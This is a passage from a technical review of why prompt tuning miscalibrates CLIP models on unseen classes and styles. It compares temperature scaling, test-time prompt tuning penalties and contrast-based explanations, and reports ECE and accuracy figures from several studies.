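| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 2.80 | 4.36 | 8.49 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 2.46 | 4.22 | 10.25 |

The more the fitted temperature improves a method's calibration on trained classes, the more it tends to harm calibration on unseen ones. The five methods that improve most on trained classes (ProGrad, KgCoOp, ProDA, PromptSRC and CoCoOp, in that order) also worsen most on unseen classes, in the same order, as the two-class example predicts. KgCoOp and ProGrad are underconfident on trained classes, so the fitted temperature raises their confidence. It also raises their confidence on unseen classes, where it was already about right.

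Some of the harm to calibration on the unseen classes may instead come from a poorly fitted temperature. On Food101 and UCF101, the fitted temperature made calibration worse for all eight models even on test images of the trained classes. The 204 calibration images for each of these datasets were evidently not representative of the test images.

ImageNet is a cleaner test because it has 25,000 calibration images. There the temperature lowered the trained-class ECE of all seven tuned models and raised the unseen-class ECE of all but CoOp. For ProDA, the ECE fell from 4.82 to 1.94 on the trained classes but rose from 1.59 to 3.90 on the unseen ones, which is worse than zero-shot CLIP without any correction. Wang and colleagues also tried density-ratio calibration, a more elaborate method that accounts for how close a test image lies to the held-out images. It lowered ProDA's trained-class ECE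 further, to 0.73, but barely helped on the unseen classes, where the ECE was still 3.86.

In a newer comparison, Sharifdeen and colleagues report the same result for two of three methods. Temperature scaling raised the unseen-class ECE of MaPLe from 5.76 to 7.28 and of KgCoOp from 3.71 to 5.18, but lowered CoOp's from 12.45 to 9.45. These figures are weak evidence because CoOp's accuracy differs between the two rows (68.32% and 66.92%). Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the rows must come from different training runs.

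### Why binning methods do not apply

Two other standard corrections, histogram binning and isotonic regression, learn a step function from old to new confidence instead of a temperature. Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that were correct. Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries from the data and never lets the function decrease.

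With more than two classes, the usual procedure learns a separate function for each class. To learn the function for "beagle", it compares the model's beagle probability for each held-out image with whether the image shows a beagle. It can't learn a function for a class without held-out images, so Wang and colleagues could report results for these methods only on the trained classes.

Pooling all classes and correcting only the confidence of the top prediction would give a calibration function that can be applied to any class name. But the function would still reflect how confidence relates to accuracy on the trained classes. A temperature fitted on those classes has the same weakness.

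### What remains with the right labels

In the CoOp test, the ECE was 7.56 even though the temperature came from the right classes. With ordinary miscalibration, that is enough for a low ECE. In the image experiments of Guo and colleagues, the ECE after temperature scaling was never above 2.35, and CoOp itself gets down to 2.57 on the trained classes.

Unless the model does worse than chance, a single temperature can remove the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy. As *T* grows from near zero to very large values, mean confidence falls continuously from 100% to 1/K, where K is the number of candidate classes. Accuracy lies between these values, so the two are equal at some temperature. Any ECE that remains at this temperature must come from some bins that are still overconfident and others that have become underconfident.

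The fitted temperature may not be exactly this one, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than the signed gap. Chance also raises the ECE, by about two points on average for test sets of these sizes if confidences are spread evenly over ten bins. The argument also depends on each dataset having its own temperature, which is likely but not certain. These factors probably don't explain the remaining error of 7.56 points.

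So CoOp's predictions on unseen classes seem to need different amounts of softening. ECE does not show whether the amount varies between classes or between images of the same class. In the same study, a correction that sets the temperature by predicted class, without using any images of the unseen classes, reached an ECE of 7.00, which gives some support for variation between classes.

### New labels without tuning

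In models without tuning, a temperature fitted on one set of classes can carry over to new ones. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 35 models, including many versions of CLIP. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, considerably lowered the ECE on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Temperatures fitted on broad classes such as "bag" also worked on narrow ones such as "backpack", and vice versa. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit the temperature.

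In the table above, zero-shot CLIP's ECE on the unseen half rose from 4.43 to 5.20, which appears to contradict this. But three quarters of the rise comes from Food101, where the temperature was a bad fit to begin with. Over the other ten datasets, the average rose from 4.69 to 4.90. Zero-shot CLIP was already fairly well calibrated on most of these datasets, so it also had less room to improve than many of the models in the other study.

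The same change of classes therefore worsens calibration very little for zero-shot CLIP but by about four points for KgCoOp, so new labels alone do not explain why the correction fails. A likely reason is that zero-shot CLIP has not been tuned on either half of the classes, so its errors on one half are a fair guide to its errors on the other. Prompt tuning fits the text features to only one half, and the errors on that half are then no longer a fair guide to the errors on the other.

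### New image styles under the same labels

Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment, keeping the classes the same and changing the images. They tuned CoOp on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 16 images per class, and tested it on four variants of ImageNet: V2 (newly collected photographs), Sketch, A (photographs that are hard for classifiers) and R (artistic renditions).

| Test images | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, CoOp | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CoOp |
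|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.86 | 1.10 | 66.73 | 71.44 |
| V2 | 2.44 | 4.19 | 60.87 | 63.55 |
| Sketch | 4.88 | 8.40 | 46.09 | 45.76 |
| A | 8.34 | 15.34 | 47.81 | 47.81 |
| R | 3.51 | 0.80 | 73.98 | 73.74 |
| Average of the four variants | 4.79 | 7.18 | 57.19 | 57.72 |

Tuning also worsens calibration here, but only by 2.4 points on average, and it improves calibration on the renditions. Accuracy hardly changes, so the extra error must come from changes in confidence.

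The paper doesn't give the signs of these errors, but one reading fits all four variants. If zero-shot CLIP was underconfident on the renditions and overconfident on the other three, and CoOp was also overconfident on those three, then tuning raised mean confidence by roughly 3 to 7 points on all four. A rise of about this size is justified on ImageNet itself, where accuracy went up by 4.7 points. Accuracy did not go up on sketches and hard photographs, so the added confidence there was overconfidence. On this reading, the rise happened to offset zero-shot CLIP's underconfidence on renditions.

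A temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs would not do much to correct CoOp's miscalibration on sketches. CoOp's ECE on the photographs is only 1.10, so the fitted temperature would be close to 1. A user could instead label some sketches of the same classes and fit a temperature on those.

New class names hurt the model more than new styles do. On the unseen half of ImageNet, CoOp's ECE was 8.6 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's. Sharifdeen and colleagues report an accuracy of 59.07% for CoOp on this half, about nine points below what Zhou and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP. With new styles, the model became overconfident but mostly kept its accuracy.

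## How tuning raises confidence on unseen classes

Wang and colleagues (2025) base their explanation on the fact that CoOp changes only the text features. They argue that tuning moves the text features of all classes apart, including classes without training images, and that this makes the model more confident about every image. Only one of the five steps in their argument follows from mathematics, and the other four rest on measurements.

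| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training moves the text features of the trained classes apart. | Measured on UCF101 |
| The text features of the unseen classes move apart too, because all classes share the learned context. | Measured on UCF101 |
| The image features stay the same, so the top logit pulls away from the others. | Measured on DTD |
| A larger lead gives a higher confidence, whether or not the prediction is right. | Follows from the softmax |
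| Accuracy keeps up with confidence on the trained classes but not on the unseen ones. | Measured on 11 datasets |

### From the loss to the text features

Cross-entropy gives some reason to expect spreading. For an image with feature *f*, the derivative of the loss with respect to the text feature of class *c* is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c}=s\,(p_c-y_c)\,f$$

where *y_c* is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. (The formula ignores the rescaling of text features to length one.) Suppose an image shows a beagle, and the model gives 70% to "beagle", 20% to "boxer" and 10% to "pug". If training could move each text feature separately, it would move the beagle feature towards the image with a weight of 0.3, and the boxer and pug features away from it with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Over many images, each text feature would move towards its own class's images and away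 from those that the model confuses with them. Classes that started close together would tend to separate.

CoOp can't move each class's text feature independently, because it learns only the context vectors that all classes share. The loss could also fall without the text features spreading apart. If they all rotated together, the distances between them would stay the same, but their similarities to the images would change. So the first step in the table is a plausible tendency that needs to be measured.

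The same goes for the unseen classes, which don't appear in the loss. Hand-written prompts provide some independent support. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) ranked 300 of them by how widely they spread the text features of the ImageNet classes, then ranked the same prompts on the class names of other datasets. The rankings agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, so a prompt that spreads the features of one list of class names usually spreads those of others. The agreement may be weaker for a prompt that CoOp has fitted to one half of a dataset.

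### Measuring the spread

Wang and colleagues measure spread with a score they call feature divergence. For each class, they take the average distance from its text feature to its *M* nearest neighbours among the other classes' text features, and then average over all *N* classes. With cosine distance, the score is

$$\mathrm{FD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\in \mathcal{N}_M(i)}\big(1-\cos(w_i,w_j)\big)$$

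The formula subtracts cosine similarity from 1 so that a higher score means the text features are more spread out, as in the paper's discussion. The paper's definition gives cosine similarity itself as an example of a distance, but similarity falls as two vectors move apart, so using it directly would make the score fall as the text features spread. With the subtraction, two identical text features have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

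In an experiment on UCF101, the weight of KgCoOp's penalty ranged from 0, which makes the method identical to CoOp, to its usual value of 8. CoOp had a much higher feature divergence than zero-shot CLIP on both the trained and the unseen classes. Large penalty weights brought the divergence on both sets of classes back towards that of zero-shot CLIP. KgCoOp was also better calibrated on the unseen classes, with an ECE of 2.95 compared with 18.09 for CoOp.

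This experiment is the best evidence for the account because it changes the spread, rather than comparing methods that differ in many ways. But the penalty ties each trained class's text feature to its original position, so it also limits rotation and any other movement. The experiment therefore shows that holding the text features in place prevents the overconfidence, but not whether limiting the spread is responsible.

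Wang and colleagues report that CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt also tend to have higher feature divergence and average confidence than zero-shot CLIP on both halves of UCF101. Yet all four are better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the unseen half, with ECEs between 2.60 and 4.39 compared with 5.52. Zero-shot CLIP may have been underconfident on the unseen half, or accuracy may have risen along with confidence.

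### From the text features to the logits

Wang and colleagues compared each DTD image's top logit with the average of its other logits. The gap was wider after tuning for both trained and unseen classes.

However, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the second-highest, which can be very different from the gap between the top logit and the average of the others. Suppose there are 23 candidate classes, two with a logit of 25 and 21 with a logit of 20. The top logit is 4.8 above the average of the others, and the confidence is 47%. If the 21 low logits fall to 15, the gap to the average doubles to 9.5, but the confidence only rises to 50% because the two leading classes are still tied.

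Sharifdeen and colleagues (2026) studied the prediction margin, the top logit minus the runner-up. They report inflated margins on unseen classes, where calibration error was larger when the margin varied more. On trained classes this correlation was negative. The results on unseen classes support the account. They also describe margins on trained classes as reduced, which is harder to reconcile with the wider gaps on DTD. In Wang and colleagues' results, both CoOp and KgCoOp raised average confidence on the trained classes, so "reduced" probably means too small for the improved accuracy, not smaller than before tuning.

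How far can text features determine the logits? For two classes, the difference between the logits is *s* times the dot product of *f* with *w*₁ − *w*₂. Since *f* has length one,

$$|z_1-z_2|\;\le\; s\,\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert \;=\; s\sqrt{2\,\big(1-\cos(w_1,w_2)\big)}$$

Text features that are close together therefore limit the lead, but only very loosely. Two text features with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still allow a lead of 14 logits, and a lead of 3 is enough for 95% confidence. Moving text features apart doesn't guarantee any lead, because an image equally similar to both gets a confidence of 50% however far apart they are. Spreading the text features makes larger leads possible, but the leads only grow if the features spread in directions that separate the images.

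### From the logits to confidence

With two classes, doubling the top class's lead over the other from 1 logit to 2 raises confidence from 73.1% to 88.1%. If the model was well calibrated before and its predictions don't change, its accuracy stays at about 73% and it becomes overconfident by about 15 points.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logits that vary from image to image. They assume two classes whose logits are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their proposition is that a larger σ gives a higher expected confidence. The proof runs as follows:

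1. Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the softmax, so μ can be set to zero.
2. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Z)), where *Z* is the absolute difference between the logits.
3. The difference between two independent normal logits is itself normal, with variance 2σ². So *Z* = √2·σ·|u|, where *u* is a standard normal variable.
4. A larger σ therefore makes every nonzero *Z* larger, and confidence rises with *Z*. The average confidence must rise too.

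The last step of the proof shows that the derivative of the expected confidence with respect to σ is positive, so expected confidence rises with σ. Raising σ from 1 to 2 increases it from about 73% to about 83%.

The proposition's most important omission is accuracy. Neither logit belongs to a true class, so the result covers only confidence. It applies equally to trained classes, where accuracy also rises and CoOp stays well calibrated.

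The restriction to two classes is less serious. Tuning won't move every logit away from the average logit by exactly the same factor, but if it did, the effect would be the same as lowering the temperature, which raises confidence for any number of classes unless all the logits are equal.

Independence is a stronger assumption. The classes in these datasets have related names, so their logits for an image are likely to rise and fall together. If the correlation between two logits is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). If σ doubles from 1 to 2 while ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this variance falls from 1 to 0.8, and the expected confidence falls with it. So a larger variance of the individual logits is not enough to raise expected confidence.

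### Why KgCoOp is underconfident on trained classes

The same account explains the opposite error, underconfidence on the trained classes. KgCoOp's penalty keeps the text features of these classes from moving far, which limits how much the top logit can exceed the others. Accuracy on these classes still rises a lot, so confidence ends up lower than accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the penalty and the cross-entropy loss pull the context vectors in opposite directions, by computing the cosine between their gradients. For KgCoOp, CoPrompt and PromptSRC, most values were between −1 and 0, so the penalties mostly worked against the fit to the training images.

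KgCoOp's confidence on the trained classes rose by at least 3.4 points, as calculated earlier, so their description of it as staying at the level of zero-shot CLIP is too strong for those classes. The penalty slowed the rise but did not stop it.

On unseen classes, KgCoOp is slightly less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, so keeping confidence near its level before tuning does little harm. Dynamic outlier regularization, the correction Wang and colleagues propose, therefore applies its penalty to words other than the trained class names.

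### When the image features move too

MaPLe and PromptSRC learn vectors in the image encoder as well, so the argument based on fixed image features doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues found more widely spread text features and wider logit gaps for these methods too, but the wider gaps could come from changes in the text features, the image features, or both. Combining MaPLe's tuned text features with the original image features, and its tuned image features with the original text features, would help separate the two effects.

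Visual prompt tuning and CLIP-Adapter adapt only the image side and still slightly raised ECE on unseen classes, so the spreading of text features can't be the only source of miscalibration.

### The opposite finding in test-time prompt tuning

Research on test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, associates more widely spread text features with better calibration. TPT starts from a prompt such as "a photo of a" and usually takes a single step for each test image. As the images have no labels, the loss is the entropy of the prediction:

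$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c\log p_c$$

TPT tunes the prompt to minimise the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. It therefore raises confidence by design, whether or not the favoured class is correct. With two classes, for example, raising confidence from 73% to 88% lowers entropy from 0.58 to 0.37.

Yoon and colleagues began with 80 hand-written prompts and zero-shot CLIP. Prompts with similar accuracy could differ considerably in ECE. To find out why, they measured how widely each prompt spread the text features, using the average distance of the text features from their mean:

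$$\mathrm{ATFD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert w_i-\bar w\rVert,\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j$$

Among prompts within 3% of the best accuracy on each dataset, those with higher average text feature dispersion (ATFD) tended to have lower ECE. The correlation averaged −0.76 across datasets for ViT-B/16 and −0.70 for ResNet-50. In a plot for Caltech101, text features from poorly calibrated prompts such as "the nearest shape in this image is" clustered together regardless of class, while those from well-calibrated prompts such as "a toy" grouped by class. TPT's text features clustered like those of the poorly calibrated prompts.

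Their method, C-TPT, therefore subtracts the dispersion, multiplied by 50, from TPT's loss. Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, instead penalise the squared cosine similarities between the text features of different classes, which pushes every pair towards a right angle. These are the average results over the 11 datasets for ViT-B/16, with all classes of each dataset as candidates:

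| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.7 | 4.43 |
| TPT | 65.0 | 11.6 |
| TPT with C-TPT's penalty | 64.8 | 5.13 |
| TPT with O-TPT's penalty | 64.4 | 4.23 |

Both penalties remove most of the miscalibration that TPT adds, but it is much less certain that they improve on zero-shot CLIP. O-TPT is better by only 0.2 points, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* found that most such methods are calibrated about as well as zero-shot CLIP or slightly worse. In that comparison, only SoC, which accounts for how similar classes are in meaning when it separates them, had a lower ECE, and the margin was small.

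The penalties also lower ECE when TPT starts from a prompt that CoOp learned on ImageNet. Over the ten other datasets, TPT alone had an ECE of 18.36, which C-TPT's penalty lowered to 10.04 and O-TPT's to 7.91. With prompts from MaPLe, O-TPT's penalty lowered the ECE from 6.94 to 4.11.

### Three measures of spread

The studies measure spread differently. Feature divergence looks at each class's nearest neighbours, C-TPT's dispersion at distances from the mean, and O-TPT's penalty at all pairs. The measures can disagree, as an extreme example with four text features shows (using one nearest neighbour for feature divergence):

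| Arrangement | Feature divergence | C-TPT's dispersion | O-TPT's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs pointing in opposite directions | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Four text features at right angles to each other | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |

The first arrangement scores higher on C-TPT's measure of spread, even though both classes in each pair have the same text feature and so cannot be told apart. The second arrangement scores higher on the other two measures. Sharifdeen and colleagues (2025) object to C-TPT on similar grounds, arguing that moving the mean does not guarantee enough space between individual classes. *A-TPT* (2025) focuses more on the closest pairs by maximising the smallest angle between text features.

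For real class names, the measures probably agree more often than they disagree. If all text features have length one and their average pairwise cosine similarity is *r*, then the mean squared distance from their centre is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert w_i-\bar w\rVert^2=\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)(1-r)$$

C-TPT's distances contain nearly the same information as the average angle. O-TPT's penalty differs mainly because it squares each similarity, which gives more weight to a few very close pairs.

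Studies also disagree about what ordinary prompt tuning does to the text features. Ahamed and colleagues report that the angles between classes shrink, which they call embedding collapse, while Wang and colleagues report that the features spread out. The studies could disagree because they use different measures. In the table, the average angle falls from 120° in the first arrangement to 90° in the second, while feature divergence rises from 0 to 1. Such extreme arrangements are unlikely in CLIP, however, and resolving the contradiction would require comparing both measures on the same tuned models.

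### Whether the findings conflict

Wang and colleagues link a wider spread of text features to higher confidence, while Yoon and colleagues link it to lower ECE. Both can be true when a model is underconfident. If a hand-written prompt's text features lie close together, the top class may lead the others by only a small margin, leaving the model with too little confidence. A prompt that spreads the features more would then be better calibrated. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether the model was overconfident or underconfident for each of the 80 prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

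Both can also be true when accuracy differs. On Flowers102, Sharifdeen and colleagues (2025) split the test images by how similar TPT's text features were to each other:

| TPT's text features | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| More similar | 62.80 | 15.97 |
| Less similar | 79.09 | 9.45 |

They take this as evidence that text features that are too close together cause poor calibration. But if TPT was overconfident on both groups, as it usually is, its mean confidence was at most 78.77% in the first group and at least 79.09% in the second. Confidence was then higher where the text features were further apart, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. Calibration was also better there, because accuracy was 16 points higher. The images in the first group may have been harder to classify.

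TPT is a more serious problem for the rule that more spread means more confidence, since Yoon and colleagues found that its text features cluster while its confidence rises. This can happen because the limit on the logits is loose. TPT fits the prompt to one image at a time, so it can raise that image's top logit relative to the others even while the text features move closer together. Yoon and colleagues' t-SNE plot is weak evidence about actual distances, though, because t-SNE does not preserve them. The plot also covers Caltech101 with ResNet-50, where TPT raised the ECE only from 4.33 to 5.04.

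The penalties may partly work by weakening TPT. Both methods take one step with the AdamW optimiser, whose first step is about the same size whether the gradient is large or small. A heavy penalty therefore mostly changes the direction of the step, leaving less of it for lowering entropy. This would also explain why O-TPT keeps only about half of TPT's gain in accuracy.

Later results fit this reading. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) replaces TPT's objective with one that does not penalise closeness. In a comparison whose ECE values match those for DTD, dispersion rose from 0.32 with TPT to 0.50, and ECE fell from 21.20 to 5.68. O-TPT, which does penalise closeness, had a dispersion of 0.47 and an ECE of 7.88. Higher dispersion can therefore be a by-product of a better objective. *D-TPT* (2025) improves calibration by changing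 how the values within each text feature are distributed, without directly separating the classes. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the link between dispersion and calibration as an empirical observation.

Forcing text features apart doesn't always lower confidence. Sharifdeen and colleagues (2025) found that O-TPT corrected C-TPT's underconfidence on Food101 and reduced overconfidence on Flowers102 and DTD. *SoC* (2026) reports that O-TPT becomes extremely overconfident with some prompt templates.

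### Adding the penalty to CoOp

In the most direct comparison, Yoon and colleagues added C-TPT's penalty to CoOp's own training. They tuned a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on ImageNet, with 16 images per class, and tested the prompt on all 11 datasets. The penalty raised the average dispersion from 0.54 to 0.71 and lowered the average ECE from 6.98 to 5.83, with ECE falling on every dataset.

This improvement does not necessarily contradict the claim that spreading causes CoOp's miscalibration. Over 40% of it comes from StanfordCars, where the ECE fell from 7.27 to 1.79 and CoOp was probably underconfident. Plain TPT, which raises confidence, also lowered the ECE on this dataset, from 7.17 to 5.63, when Yoon and colleagues applied it to a published CoOp prompt. If CoOp was underconfident there, more spread and more confidence would improve calibration, as Wang and colleagues' account implies.

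The average gain is also smaller than the difference between two CoOp prompts. The published CoOp prompt has an average ECE of 5.52 with the same encoder, lower than both zero-shot CLIP (5.61) and the 5.83 that Yoon and colleagues reached with the penalty. CoOp trained on all of ImageNet is not badly calibrated on other datasets, so this experiment had little overconfidence to remove.

A better test would add the same penalty to CoOp in the experiment that splits the classes into trained and unseen halves, where the unseen-class ECE is about 14, and report mean confidence as well as ECE. If spreading the text features makes CoOp overconfident, the penalty should raise its confidence on the unseen classes further.

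## How tuning weakens discrimination among unseen classes

A model can also become overconfident because it starts choosing the wrong class more often. Feature divergence can't detect this because it compares text features only with each other, not with images. In the first version of *Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (January 2025), Lv, Chen and colleagues named poor discrimination on unseen classes as the root cause of miscalibration. Their evidence was weak, and they dropped the claim when they revised the paper in July 2026. But the claim is partly right, because lost accuracy accounts for most of CoOp's average shift towards overconfidence on unseen classes.

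### What contrast measures

The claim covers two kinds of discrimination. Inter-class discrimination is the ability to tell classes apart. It is poor when an image is almost as similar to another class's text feature as to its own class's, as may happen with a Boeing 737-300 and a 737-400. Intra-class discrimination concerns the images within one class. It is poor when they vary so much that some fit the class name badly, as with two very different plates of the same dish.

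Lv and colleagues use a single measure for both, called contrast. For an image with feature *f* and true class *y*, it is the similarity to the true class minus the similarity to the closest wrong class:

$$\text{contrast}(x)=\cos(f,w_y)-\max_{j\neq y}\cos(f,w_j)$$

The contrast of a dataset is the average contrast of its images. Suppose a photograph of a beagle has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to "beagle", 0.25 to "boxer" and 0.20 to "pug". Its contrast is 0.02, or 2 logits after multiplying by the logit scale of 100. If its similarity to "beagle" were 0.24, its contrast would be −0.01, and the model would choose "boxer". An image has positive contrast exactly when the model classifies it correctly (ignoring ties), so accuracy is the share of images with positive contrast.

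Lv and colleagues illustrated their claim with two datasets. On FGVCAircraft, where the classes look much alike, average contrast was negative and the tuned model was overconfident. On Food101, where the images within a class vary a lot, average contrast was positive and the tuned model was underconfident. They also plotted contrast against ECE on all 11 datasets and found that datasets with lower contrast tended to have higher ECE for both KgCoOp and MaPLe.

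### Problems with the evidence

The datasets compared here already differed in difficulty before tuning. According to the paper's appendix, zero-shot CLIP classifies 35.93% of the unseen-class images correctly on FGVCAircraft and 91.15% on Food101. Zero-shot CLIP also tends to be worse calibrated on the harder datasets. Across the 11 datasets, the correlation between its accuracy and its ECE is −0.63, compared with −0.78 for KgCoOp and −0.83 for MaPLe. Contrast is closely tied to accuracy, so much of the relation between contrast and ECE probably existed before tuning. Lv and colleagues did not compare contrast before and after tuning, which would have shown how much of the relation tuning added. Even with that comparison, a correlation would not show that low contrast causes miscalibration, because a third factor, such as unfamiliar images, could affect both.

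Negative average contrast is also not a sign of overconfidence when there are many classes, because a calibrated model can have it too. Suppose a model chooses among ten classes, and its top class always leads each of the other nine by 1 logit. Its confidence is then 23.2%, and it is calibrated if it is right on 23.2% of the images. The contrast is +1 logit for the images it gets right and −1 for the 76.8% it gets wrong, so the average is −0.54. (With only two classes, a calibrated model can't have a negative average, because it is right at least half the time at every confidence level.) On FGVCAircraft, zero-shot CLIP gets almost two thirds of the images wrong, so average contrast may well have been negative before tuning too.

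A different weakness of the Food101 example is that there is very little miscalibration to explain. The paper's five tuned models have unseen-class ECEs between 1.16 and 1.94 on this dataset, compared with 1.79 for zero-shot CLIP, so any underconfidence averages less than two points. Four of the five are also slightly more accurate than zero-shot CLIP there, so tuning did not generally weaken discrimination.

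Lv and colleagues also did not measure how much the images within a class vary. They attributed the variation to the Food101 dataset as a whole. Contrast can't be used to measure this variation because it is the difference between two similarities, and it can be low either because a wrong class is too close to the image or because the true class is too far from it.

CoOp loses the most accuracy on unseen classes in the results of Wang and colleagues (2025), so it is the most obvious method for testing this explanation. Lv and colleagues left it out because they saw little value in calibrating a model with such low accuracy. They tested CoCoOp, KgCoOp, MaPLe, ProGrad and PromptSRC instead.

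In their appendix, they even argue against lost accuracy as the explanation, attributing the tuned models' larger ECE to higher average confidence than zero-shot CLIP's. This is hard to reconcile with poor discrimination as the root cause, since a model that discriminates less well makes more errors. The appendix's table of mean confidences can't settle the matter, because it contradicts the paper's own ECE values. For zero-shot CLIP on the unseen half of ImageNet, the table lists a confidence of 74% and an accuracy of 68.11%. The ECE must be at least as large as this gap of about 6 points, but the paper reports 2.10.

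### Why average contrast cannot determine calibration

Two models can have the same average contrast and the same accuracy but very different calibration errors. In this example, each model classifies four images and chooses between two classes:

| Model | Contrast of the four images, in logits | Average contrast | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +3, −3, −3 | 0 | 50% | 95.3% |
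| B | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 50% | 52.5% |

Model A is overconfident by 45 points and model B by 2.5 points. The average does not show this difference because positive and negative values cancel, whereas confidence depends on how far the top class leads, whether or not it is correct.

When the model classifies an image correctly, the image's contrast equals the prediction margin (both in logits), because the closest wrong class is the runner-up. When the model is wrong, the closest wrong class is the predicted class, so contrast is the true class's logit minus the predicted class's logit. The size of this gap is at least the margin, and can exceed it because the true class may rank third or lower. With two classes, the margin is the absolute value of the contrast.

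Averaging therefore mixes three quantities. With two classes, if *a* is the accuracy, *m*₊ the average margin of right predictions and *m*₋ that of wrong ones, then

$$\text{average contrast}=a\,m_{+}-(1-a)\,m_{-}$$

A model can raise its average contrast without getting any more images right, by increasing its lead on images it already classifies correctly. That also raises its confidence, so if it was already overconfident, its calibration gets worse while contrast improves.

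### Accuracy and ECE before and after tuning

The appendix of the first version contains a better test than the comparison of datasets. It lists accuracy and ECE on the unseen classes of each dataset, for zero-shot CLIP and all five tuned models, which makes it possible to check whether losing accuracy on a dataset goes with worse calibration there. FGVCAircraft and DTD give different answers:

| Model | Accuracy, FGVCAircraft | ECE, FGVCAircraft | Accuracy, DTD | ECE, DTD |
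|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 35.93 | 6.57 | 60.87 | 9.45 |
| CoCoOp | 32.81 | 13.43 | 55.35 | 13.27 |
| ProGrad | 31.45 | 10.19 | 52.05 | 5.81 |
| KgCoOp | 30.59 | 10.74 | 51.29 | 5.10 |
| PromptSRC | 27.99 | 15.41 | 62.88 | 4.83 |
| MaPLe | 22.32 | 16.52 | 46.26 | 20.77 |

On FGVCAircraft, every tuned model is less accurate and worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, and MaPLe, the least accurate, has the highest ECE. On DTD, KgCoOp loses 9.6 points of accuracy, yet its ECE falls from 9.45 to 5.10. CoCoOp is four points more accurate than KgCoOp there, but its ECE is more than twice as high.

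KgCoOp probably improved calibration on DTD because zero-shot CLIP was underconfident. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence could have been as low as 51.4%, which is its accuracy minus its ECE. If KgCoOp kept confidence near that level, the fall in accuracy from 60.9% to 51.3% would have brought accuracy close to confidence. If zero-shot CLIP was instead overconfident by its full ECE, its mean confidence was 70.3%, and KgCoOp must have lowered it by at least 13.9 points. That seems less likely because KgCoOp keeps text features close to their original positions.

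Five methods and 11 datasets give 55 such comparisons with zero-shot CLIP:

- In 33 of them, accuracy on the unseen classes fell. ECE rose in 20 of these cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one.
- In the other 22, accuracy rose. ECE fell in 19 of these cases and rose in three, by less than a point each time.

When tuning improves accuracy on unseen classes, it usually improves calibration too. When tuning lowers accuracy, its effect on calibration depends much more on the method. Across datasets, the correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in ECE is −0.97 for MaPLe, −0.70 for PromptSRC and −0.51 for CoCoOp, but −0.15 for ProGrad and +0.10 for KgCoOp.

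Each method's correlation is based on 11 datasets, so it can depend on very few of them. Without FGVCAircraft, PromptSRC's correlation shrinks to −0.25. MaPLe's strong correlation comes from DTD, EuroSAT, FGVCAircraft and Flowers102, where accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points and ECE rose by 8 to 11. On the other seven datasets, both changed by less than 3 points.

The same average loss of accuracy can come with quite different calibration errors. ProGrad and MaPLe both average 70.13% accuracy on unseen classes, 4.2 points below zero-shot CLIP. But ProGrad's average ECE is 5.04, only slightly above zero-shot CLIP's 4.64, while MaPLe's is 7.80.

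In separate runs of the same method, the more accurate run had the lower ECE for all four methods compared. MaPLe was 3.8 points more accurate on unseen classes in the experiments of Wang and colleagues (2025) than in those of Lv and colleagues, and its ECE was 2.3 points lower. CoCoOp and KgCoOp instead had higher accuracy and lower ECE in the results of Lv and colleagues, although the differences were below one point. CoOp kept more of its accuracy and was better calibrated in the experiments of Sharifdeen and colleagues. This is only modest support for the role of lost accuracy, because the runs may differ in other ways.

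### The revised claim

The July 2026 version, retitled *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, identifies the "key driving factor" as a mismatch between how much tuning changes the logits and how much it changes accuracy. It no longer calls poor discrimination the root cause. Accuracy is still part of the explanation, but in this account miscalibration depends on whether the model's outputs keep changing after accuracy has stopped improving.

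The main new evidence comes from following one model through training, which the first version did not do. Lv and colleagues tuned MaPLe on StanfordCars and measured accuracy, ECE and the change in the logits after every epoch (one pass through the training images). On the unseen classes, they describe three stages:

1. Early in training, accuracy improves and ECE falls.
2. Accuracy then changes only gradually, while ECE passes its minimum and starts to rise.
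3. Late in training, accuracy declines and ECE rises markedly.

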